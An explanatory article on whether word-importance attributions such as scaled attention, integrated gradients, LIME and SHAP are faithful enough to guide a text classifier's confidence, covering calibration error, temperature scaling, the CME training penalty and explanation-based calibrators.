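# Whether word-importance explanations are faithful enough to guide a classifier's confidence

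## Word importance, confidence and what "faithful" means

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed classes, such as film reviews into "positive" and "negative". With each answer it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which people commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) gives two motivating examples. The first is the review "a fast funny highly enjoyable movie". A sentiment classifier might label it positive with confidence 0.95, and an attribution method, which scores each word by how much it contributed to the output, might highlight "enjoyable". The second example, "It's about following your dreams no matter what your parents think", contains no word that plainly praises or condemns. If the classifier labelled it negative, also with confidence 0.95, and no word received a high score,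 a reader might well feel that 0.95 was too high.

Since 2021, researchers have acted on this intuition by building systems that use attributions to change the confidence a classifier reports. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether the highlights reflect what drives the output or only appear to, and on whether even accurate highlights justify changing the confidence. A classifier may have relied on "enjoyable" and still have misread the review.

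### From raw scores to calibrated confidence

A neural classifier first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Logits of 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give a confidence of $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.95$. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with this confidence are right 95% of the time.

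Calibration is the name for that guarantee. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The condition concerns collections of predictions. A single review with a single label cannot show whether 0.8 was the correct number for it.

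Nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$ with finite data, so researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the accuracy (the share of right answers) with the average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

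Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 reviews, and they fall into three groups.

| Group | Reviews | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Middling | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Low | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.07 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.075$, or 7.5%. The classifier is overconfident in the top two groups and slightly underconfident in the bottom one, and taking absolute values keeps these errors from cancelling. One weakness of the measure is that a classifier reporting 0.78 for all 100 of these reviews would get a perfect score of zero.

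Errors of this size are common. Guo and colleagues found that ECE was typically between 4% and 10% across image and document classifiers. On one image benchmark, a 110-layer network reached 16.5%, while a smaller, older and less accurate network stayed under 5%. They suggest a cause but don't claim to have proved it. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in those predictions, and the inflated confidence carries over to new inputs.

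Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

One chooses the $T$ that makes the true labels of a held-out dataset most probable, without changing the network. With $T = 2$, logits of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change. On two-class film-review data, the procedure cut a sentiment classifier's ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%. Variants with a separate factor for each class or a full matrix of factors also reduced it to 1.84%.

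A calibration method that uses attributions needs to outperform temperature scaling, which takes little compute. Temperature scaling also makes comparisons between models cleaner. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to remove differences in models' general level of confidence, which it treats as a confounder that can hide differences in calibration.

Temperature scaling uses only the logits and ignores the words. Two reviews with the same logits get the same confidence as each other, both before and after scaling, however different their text. With two classes, scaling also never changes the ranking of reviews from most to least confident. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same source, and a temperature that suits film reviews may not suit product reviews. If attributions can contribute anything, it would be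 in addressing these limits.

### How attribution methods score words

$F(x)$ is the classifier's output for the class it predicts, $x_i$ is the $i$-th word of the input, and $a_i$ is that word's score. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the gradient formulas below give one value per coordinate. The word's score combines these values.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's representation changes:

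$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The absolute value hides whether a word speaks for the predicted class or against it. Multiplying the signed gradient by the input restores the sign:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution, so the two formulas can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues show this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) with a model of two investments whose final value is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final value if it goes into the second investment. But if someone has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, and the first accounts for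 most of the final value.

Both formulas also fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Softmax probabilities level off in the same way. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the difference between the logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and less than 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. Gradients of the probability therefore tend to shrink where confidence is highest, so large scores and high confidence may not go together. Gradients of the logit don't shrink for this reason.

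Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets past the flat region by starting from a reference input $x'$, or baseline, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For text the usual baseline is a sequence of all-zero embeddings. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change in the output. That is an instance of a general property, completeness:

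$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This property, completeness, is a weak condition, because a method that gave the entire difference to the first word of every review would satisfy it. Since the two outputs already fix the total of the scores, any further information has to lie in how the method divides that total among the words.

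Attention offers a different kind of score, one that the network computes anyway. An attention layer assigns each word a non-negative weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of the words' representations. The simplest attribution is just $a_i = \alpha_i$. The trouble is that a weight records how much of a word enters the mixture and leaves out what the mixture then does to the output. The weights also add up to 1 for every review, whether it is full of evidence or has none. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention weights are only noisy indicators of importance, and among the alternatives they tested was the product of each weight and the gradient of the output with respect to it:

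$$a_i = \alpha_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

This is scaled attention, the score that Li and colleagues later chose for their calibration method.

LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. Both mask random subsets of the words, run the classifier on each mutilated text and fit a simple linear model to the results. Let $z_i = 1$ if word $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked, and let $F(z)$ be the classifier's output on the masked text. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), looks for the weights that minimise

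$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl[F(z) - \bigl(a_0 + \sum_i a_i z_i\bigr)\Bigr]^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to texts that stay close to the original, and a limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The fitted $a_i$ are the attributions.

SHAP borrows its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. A word's score is its average effect when one adds it to the other words in every possible order. For a text of $n$ words, with $S$ running over all sets of words that leave out word $i$,

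$$a_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

For the two-word review "not good", suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 with both words masked, 0.4 with only "not" visible, 0.9 with only "good" visible and 0.1 with both visible. Adding "not" lowers the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes after "good", which averages to $-0.45$. Adding "good" raises it by 0.4 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.3 if it comes after "not", which averages to $+0.05$. The scores add up to $-0.40$, the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so completeness holds. But the near-zero score for "good" makes the word look irrelevant, even though it raises the probability when "not" is masked and lowers it when "not" is visible.

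A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so exact computation is rarely practical. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a LIME-style regression recovers the Shapley values under a specific choice of the weights $\pi(z)$, so SHAP, like LIME, can work from random masks. They also showed that LIME's own weights do not guarantee completeness, which they call local accuracy.

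Each of these methods therefore depends on a decision about what it means for a word to be absent, or what to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. The choice visibly affects the explanations. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues show in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) that different methods can produce contradictory highlights for the same tweet and model.

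### Faithful, plausible, calibrated

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against preferring the highlights that make more sense when two methods highlight different words. They distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that forecast.

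An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that no person would offer as reasons. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so it was a useful cue for the classifier and the highlights were probably quite faithful.

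People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, and Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement of the explanations from the test. The usual tests instead remove words and measure how the model's output changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use two of these. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only the highlighted words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when those words are removed. In the text-classification experiments of *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily have highlights that agreed with the ones people had marked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes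 validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so counterexamples can always be found, and they think we should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose. Changing a classifier's confidence is one such purpose, but it may not require faithfulness at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights completely misrepresent the classifier, yet they help people make better decisions. A program could also use them to adjust confidence effectively, by lowering it when punctuation is highlighted.

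This puzzle arises because faithfulness relates an explanation to a model, while calibration relates the model's confidence to the truth. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the true label, and Serrano and Smith say explicitly that a faithful account of why a model was wrong still counts as a good explanation. Because calibration doesn't take the model's reasons into account, a classifier that relies on "Posting" can be perfectly calibrated on messages from the same newsgroups, where the header predicts the class, and badly overconfident on messages from anywhere else. Concluding that a model's confidence should be lower because it relied on this word therefore requires a further premise connecting what a model relies on with how often it is right.

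Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test called confidence indication, which checks how well a model's confidence can be predicted from its attributions. For each input, they measure how far the attribution scores for the predicted class differ from those for the other classes, feed the result to a simple regression and record the average error. A small error means that the attributions track the model's confidence. If that confidence is inflated, attributions that do well on this test will reflect the inflation.

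### Three uses, four views

Researchers have used attributions to improve confidence estimates in different ways. Li and colleagues add a training penalty that applies when a wrongly classified example has larger attributions, weighted by confidence, than a correctly classified one. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, leave the classifier unchanged and feed LIME or SHAP scores to a calibrator, a much smaller model that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right.

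The remaining approach works on the training data. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, start from mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training examples and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Training a network to predict "70% positive, 30% negative" for a blended review should make it less likely to become overconfident. Park and Caragea split the training examples into easy and hard halves, according to how far the logit of the true class exceeded the others during training. Instead of pairing examples at random, they then blend each one with two from the opposite half, those whose saliency maps are most and least similar to its own.

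Their map has a misleading name. It is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits, so it has one entry per class and none per word. For the standard cross-entropy loss, each entry is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, $|p_k - y_k|$. Two reviews with no words in common have identical maps if they share a label and the classifier gives them the same probabilities. People cite this work alongside attribution-based calibration, but its results are not evidence about word importance.

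Four views of the matter have taken shape:

- Li and colleagues hold that clear evidence in the words should go with high confidence and weak evidence with low confidence, and that training can enforce the match.
- On the view that best fits the calibrator of Ye and Durrett, attributions need only help to predict errors, and their faithfulness requires no separate proof.
- Sceptics regard attributions as too unreliable to act on, and can point to the disagreements between methods and the ease of manipulating heat-maps that Sarpong and Commey document.
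- *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reverses the order of work: calibrate the model first, and better explanations will follow.

They disagree on four questions. Do the highlighted words drive the classifier's output? Do attributions add information to the confidence score that the classifier's probabilities do not already contain? Does knowing what a model relied on show whether its answer is right? And do the reported calibration gains also appear on data and models beyond the original benchmarks?

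## The view that clear evidence in the words should mean high confidence

Li and colleagues want a classifier's confidence to follow the intuition behind their two film reviews. When the classifier detects a strongly indicative pattern, its words should have high attributions for the predicted class and low ones for every other class. When no word has a high attribution for any class, the classifier has little evidence, and its confidence should be low. Their method, CME, is meant to train the classifier to follow this rule.

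The rule treats attributions as "facts about model behaviors". There is a good case for this, because an attribution method calculates its scores from the model's own weights and activations, or from its outputs on altered inputs, without using anyone's opinion of the text. The scores may be hard to interpret, but the model produces them as much as it produces the logits. If logits can support a confidence estimate, other quantities from the same computation might support a better one.

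For attribution methods with completeness, part of the rule follows from arithmetic. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 0.5 on an empty baseline and 0.95 on a 30-word review. The attributions must add up to 0.45. If no word stands out, each contributes about 0.015, and the prediction rests on many small pieces of evidence. Such a prediction isn't necessarily less likely to be right, because a reviewer can make a point clearly through thirty mild words. The arithmetic doesn't apply to scaled attention, the score that CME uses, because scaled attention lacks completeness. In CME, any link between the size of these scores and the model's confidence comes from training.

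Training also makes the method more flexible than temperature scaling, because changing the network's weights can raise the classifier's confidence on one review and lower it on another that had the same logits.

### How the training penalty works

CME adds one term to the ordinary training loss. For each batch of training examples, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the batch. Record the confidence $c_i$ of each example $i$ and whether the prediction is right, and compute the usual classification loss.
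2. Take the attention weights from the second-to-last layer. BERT-style models put a special marker at the start of every input and classify the text from that marker's final representation, so CME uses the weights that run from the marker to each word. It leaves out the weights on other special markers.
3. Compute each word's scaled attention from these weights, and take the absolute value.
4. Put the absolute values through a softmax, so that each example has a vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ of positive scores that add up to 1.
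5. Take the length of that vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiply it by the confidence.
6. Compare every wrongly classified example in the batch with every correctly classified one, and add a penalty wherever the wrong one has the higher result.
7. Update the classifier's weights to reduce the classification loss and the penalty together.

Written out for word $w$ of example $i$, with attention weight $\alpha_{i,w}$ and output $\hat{y}_i$, the attribution is

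$$r_{i,w} = \left|\alpha_{i,w}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial \alpha_{i,w}}\right|, \qquad a_{i,w} = \frac{e^{r_{i,w}}}{\sum_{v} e^{r_{i,v}}}$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CME}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classify}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \max\bigl(0,\; t_i - t_j\bigr)^2\,\mathbb{1}[e_i > e_j], \qquad t_i = \lVert \mathbf{a}_i \rVert_2 \; c_i$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}[e_i > e_j]$ picks out the pairs in which $i$ is wrong and $j$ is right. $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the classification loss. Examples are compared only within a batch, because comparing all pairs in a training set of half a million examples would take far too long. A batch of 32 with three mistakes has $3 \times 29 = 87$ pairs of a wrong and a right example.

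Take one pair of seven-word inputs. In the misclassified one, a single word has a score of 0.57, another has 0.13 and the remaining five have 0.06 each, which gives a vector of length 0.6. Its confidence is 0.9, so $t_i = 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. In the correctly classified one, three words have 0.2 and four have 0.1. The length is 0.4, the confidence is 0.8, and $t_j = 0.32$. The penalty is $(0.54 - 0.32)^2 = 0.22^2 \approx 0.048$, which the classifier's designer then multiplies by $\lambda$. (As the example suggests, the length depends on how unevenly the scores are spread over the words.)

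The formula allows this penalty to be removed without changing either confidence. Lowering the misclassified example's confidence from 0.9 to about 0.53 would remove it, but so would stretching the other example's vector from 0.4 to 0.675.

The form of the penalty comes from *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low, and the penalty is meant to make wrong answers rank below right ones in confidence. The formula is the same except that it compares only the confidences, $c_i$ and $c_j$. For the pair above it gives $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. On a dataset of questions and candidate answer sentences, this simpler penalty reduced BERT's area under the risk–coverage curve, a measure of how many errors get through as the classifier answers more questions, from 111.9 to 100.1,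 and accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.9%. CME adds the factor $\lVert \mathbf{a}_i \rVert_2$, and Li and colleagues report in their ablation that using confidence alone generally gives a higher ECE.

Xin and colleagues also point out that selective prediction and calibration are different goals, since selective prediction depends on how examples rank relative to each other and calibration depends on the overall level of confidence. A classifier that assigns 0.98 confidence to all its mistakes and 0.99 to all its correct answers would incur no penalty from their formula but would still be badly calibrated. The penalty can improve calibration in practice because large classifiers are typically overconfident, and it reduces high confidence in wrong answers.

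The loss only loosely matches the intuition behind it. If we swap the two vector lengths in the worked pair, so that the misclassified input has the flat attributions and the correctly classified one has the uneven ones, the results become $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ and $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the penalty is zero. But a wrong prediction made with confidence 0.9 and no standout word is the case that motivated the method, the review about following your dreams. CME penalises it less than a wrong prediction with one dominant word. The loss discourages mistakes from having high confidence and concentrated attributions at once, so a defender of the method has to hope that the two will decrease together during training.

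The loss also uses attributions for only one class, so it never compares classes. Li and colleagues' intuition involved both high scores for the predicted class and low scores for the others.

It is unclear which class the method uses. Li and colleagues define the attribution as belonging to the true class, but the gradient in their formula is that of $\hat{y}$, the prediction. The difference matters only for misclassified examples, which are the ones the penalty acts on most directly. If the attributions are for the predicted class, training flattens the evidence behind a wrong answer, as the intuition requires, but if they are for the true class, it flattens the influence of words on the probability of the right answer, which is hard to justify. The choice doesn't matter when there are only two classes and the output is a probability, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so their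 gradients are equal and opposite, and taking absolute values removes the sign. However, two of the three tasks in the experiments have more than two classes.

Attributions are needed only during training. The finished classifier takes a text and outputs its softmax confidence in the usual way, with no extra computation.

### Calibration on six datasets

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks using BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models widely used for classification at the time. Each task has one dataset for training and in-domain testing and another for out-of-domain testing.

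- Natural language inference asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifiers trained on SNLI and also faced MNLI, which covers more kinds of text.
- Paraphrase detection asks whether two texts mean the same. Training used QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the out-of-domain test used TPPDB, pairs of Twitter posts that share a link.
- Commonsense reasoning asks for the most sensible of four continuations. Training used SWAG. The out-of-domain test, HellaSWAG, contains wrong answers that its makers selected to fool language models.

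They trained each model with five random seeds for at most three epochs, measured ECE with ten bins and averaged the results. The table gives ECE in per cent before temperature scaling, which lowers some of these numbers sharply.

| Test data | BERT | BERT with CME | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 2.71 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
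| SWAG (in-domain) | 2.49 | 1.16 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.62 | 1.57 |
| TPPDB (out-of-domain) | 8.51 | 7.77 | 9.55 | 9.26 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 12.62 | 11.64 | 11.93 | 9.01 |

CME does better in all twelve comparisons. It reduces error by about 30% to 57% in-domain, and by more than 60% for BERT on MNLI. It helps much less on the other two out-of-domain sets. BERT improves by about one point on HellaSWAG, where the standard deviation across seeds is 2.8 points for the ordinary model and 1.8 for CME. RoBERTa improves by 0.29 points on TPPDB, which is also less than the variation between seeds. So before temperature scaling, CME clearly helps on familiar data and on MNLI, but it may do little where calibration is worst.

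Accuracy on the test sets barely changed. The largest difference in either direction was 0.66 percentage points, when RoBERTa went from 78.79% to 79.45% on MNLI. The lower ECE therefore came from different confidences, not from a more accurate classifier. The result on HellaSWAG's development set, which researchers use for tuning, looks odd. RoBERTa with CME was right 42.01% of the time there, against 59.03% for the ordinary model, but the two were almost equal on the test set.

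Li and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that gave the lowest ECE on development data, which was $\lambda = 0.05$ for BERT and $\lambda = 1.0$ for RoBERTa. This is a reasonable way to tune a calibration method, but the ordinary models had no comparable setting to tune for ECE, which may explain some of the in-domain advantage.

Li and colleagues also print individual predictions, including one where the premise is a child jumping off a platform into a pool and the hypothesis is that the child is swimming. SNLI labels the hypothesis as following from the premise. Ordinary BERT spread its probability almost evenly and gave this label 30.54%, while BERT with CME gave it 67.87%. The example illustrates a corrected answer, though they offer it as a sign of better calibration. A careful reader might well prefer ordinary BERT's near-even split, because jumping into a pool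 isn't yet swimming.

### Why scaled attention

Li and colleagues give two reasons for using scaled attention as their attribution method. Chrysostomou and Aletras had found it more faithful than the alternatives they compared it with. It is also differentiable and calculated from the model's internal parameters, so a training procedure can act on it, which would be hard with LIME or SHAP.

Only the first reason bears on whether the scores accurately describe the model's behaviour, and it concerns models that weren't trained to have particular attributions. When the loss includes the attributions, training can change them, and scores that were faithful in an ordinary classifier may no longer be faithful.

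Li and colleagues list the reliability and fidelity of explanation methods as a limitation of their method. They add that this doesn't undermine their main contribution, since using explanations in training does improve calibration. Elsewhere they remark that even if a network can't be interpreted, CME at least makes its confidence unbiased. This fallback is sensible, but it gives up the original argument. If the method is justified by its ECE alone, it doesn't matter whether the attributions describe the model accurately, and any other quantity that lowered ECE equally would work as well.

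### Training on attributions since 2022

CME dates from 2022, when BERT and RoBERTa were standard test models. Researchers have since done much work on using a classifier's attributions to train it, mostly to improve accuracy, robustness or the explanations themselves. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) divides the field into methods that use human annotations and methods that don't. CME belongs to the second group because it doesn't use human labels for which words should matter.

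Its first author and two co-authors went on to work on the explanations. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, train a classifier's attention to agree with integrated gradients. They mask the words with the lowest integrated-gradients scores to get a shortened text $\tilde{x}$, and add to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{att}(x);\, \text{IG}(x)\bigr) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{att}(\tilde{x});\, \text{IG}(x)\bigr),$$

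where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution over words is from another. Further terms make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness improved on six datasets, at the price of 2.1 times the training time. The premise of the work is that attributions from ordinary classifiers are often unfaithful and fragile, and that the classifier is partly to blame. That is a less trusting position than the one behind CME a year earlier.

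*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a related loss with targets from outside the classifier. It penalises the squared distance between RoBERTa's integrated gradients and a target set of word scores. The target combines integrated gradients from an earlier training run, LIME scores from the much larger Llama 3 8B, and scores from a new method that shows Llama the full list of classes. With all the training data for Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 classes, accuracy rose from 92.63% to 93.51%. On altered questions containing misleading keywords, it rose from 70.29% to 84.97%, but the new method also supplied those keywords, so this test shares a source with the training.

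The same work reports that LIME and SHAP tend to highlight words that several similar classes share, which is a problem for the rule that strong evidence should mean high confidence. "Alarm" scores high both in a request to set an alarm and in a request to check one. An input may therefore contain an obvious, high-scoring word that does not show which of two classes is right. Most of the ordinary model's mistakes were between classes that shared highlighted words. Li and colleagues' intuition covers this case, because "alarm" would not have a low score for the rival class, but their loss does not, because it is applied to one class at a time.

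Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, instead train a single model to classify a text and score the relevance of its words at the same time. The scores agree well with the words people mark, although training uses no such markings. This agreement makes the scores plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

Other researchers train on human rationales, the words that annotators marked as reasons for a label, and have checked whether changing a model's attributions changes what it relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers so that attention in the top layer would match the rationales. They then measured the percentage of the time that a marked word scored above an unmarked one, where chance is 50. For top-layer attention,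 the figure rose from 35.6 to 78.6. It barely changed for gradient times input (50.7 to 50.6) or for DecompX, a method that traces contributions through the whole network (58.5 to 58.4). For one other method, it rose modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5. The classifier had apparently reduced the loss by changing its top layer, while still using much the same words in the layers below.

Even so, those classifiers did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one set of film reviews, the average score rose from 91.0 to 93.1. So a benchmark gain from training on attributions doesn't prove that the model has started using the intended evidence. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a close match on attributions spanning all the layers, most of the other methods did show a change, but classification got worse.

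Like the setup that failed, CME acts on attention in a single layer near the top, and the worked pair showed that the penalty can fall while both confidences stay the same. CME differs in that it multiplies attention by the gradient, which takes into account what the later layers do with each word, and sets no target for particular words. Ferreira and colleagues' method, which compares several attribution methods before and after training, could show whether CME-trained classifiers rearrange their attention in the same way.

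Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained attention towards human rationales in some models and towards randomly chosen words in others. Random words often improved classification just as much. They suggest that the extra loss acts as noise and keeps the model from overfitting. Consistent with this, models trained on shuffled labels began to memorise the labels only when the extra loss was absent. SHAP explanations hardly changed in either case. The same explanation may apply to CME, since anything that slows overfitting may also reduce overconfidence. Shuffling CME's attributions between examples would test this.

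Their last experiment gives more support to training on attributions. They planted a shortcut in 500 film reviews by ending the sentences of many positive ones with exclamation marks and those of many negative ones with question marks. With the shortcut in 75% of the training reviews, ordinary BERT scored only 0.55 on unaltered reviews (on F1, an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 1). Training attention towards human rationales raised this to 0.83, while training it towards random words raised it only to 0.57, so the choice of words mattered and the training changed the classifier's behaviour. The rationale-trained BERT still relied on the shortcut, though, scoring 0.01 on reviews whose punctuation pointed to the wrong label.

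Results in this line of work are often mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models to focus their attention on human rationales, using six datasets. BERT improved on topics it had not seen in training, but the gains were not consistent across tasks and models.

Two studies from late 2026 found a similar gap in image classifiers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on backgrounds with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training the classifier to keep its attributions on the clothing increased the share that fell there by up to 14 percentage points, averaged over settings, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut no longer predicted the class. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.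 Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-scan classifier to give consistent heat-maps when an image is flipped or cropped, a method that, like CME, needs no human targets. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%, but of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

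These later studies evaluate their methods on accuracy, robustness or explanation quality, so they neither confirm nor refute CME's calibration results. Li and colleagues had proposed free-text explanations as a next step, and one follow-up, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), does measure how well calibrated language models are after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. But such reasoning doesn't give each word a score, so the study can't test the rule that strong attributions should go with high confidence.

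## The view that explanations need only predict errors

Li and colleagues fell back on the argument that their method lowers calibration error even if its attributions are unreliable. One could also take this as a main position and hold that an attribution is useful if it helps to tell right answers from wrong ones on held-out data, whether or not it describes the classifier accurately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates an explanation's utility, meaning its help towards some goal, from its faithfulness and its plausibility. On the error-prediction view, utility is enough when the goal is to adjust confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong, would fully meet that standard.

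Ye and Durrett provide an example of this view, although they never put it this way. They claim that attributions can help predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar data, and their evidence is performance on held-out examples. They also suggest that their features describe the model's "reasoning" and that a model which behaves as people expect for the task may be more trustworthy. This stronger suggestion assumes that the attributions are at least roughly faithful, which they don't test. Their method doesn't need that assumption, though. They fit it only to predict whether the model's answer was right, so any feature that helps predict this can be useful, however it relates to the model's computation. The claim that faithfulness is unnecessary is therefore an inference from how the method works.

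### From masked words to a new confidence score

Ye and Durrett consider a user who can query a model but can't retrain it, perhaps because a company sells access to it as a service, and who wants to use it on a new kind of text. Their main task is extractive question answering, in which the model finds the answer to a question inside a passage. The model is RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They assume that 500 questions with known answers are available for each new kind of text.

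1. Run the model on each question and passage, and record its answer and the probabilities of its five most likely answers.
2. Mask random subsets of the words about 2,000 times, query the model on each altered text, and compute LIME or SHAP attributions for the answer it originally gave.
3. Label every word with its place in the input (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech, using 25 tags such as "proper noun".
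4. Add up the attributions of all words with the same label.
5. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose combined votes give a score, to predict from these sums and a few other features whether the model's answer is right.
6. On new questions, replace the model's confidence with the forest's score.

In symbols, the feature for word type $v$ is

$$F(v) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{word } i \text{ has type } v} a_i$$

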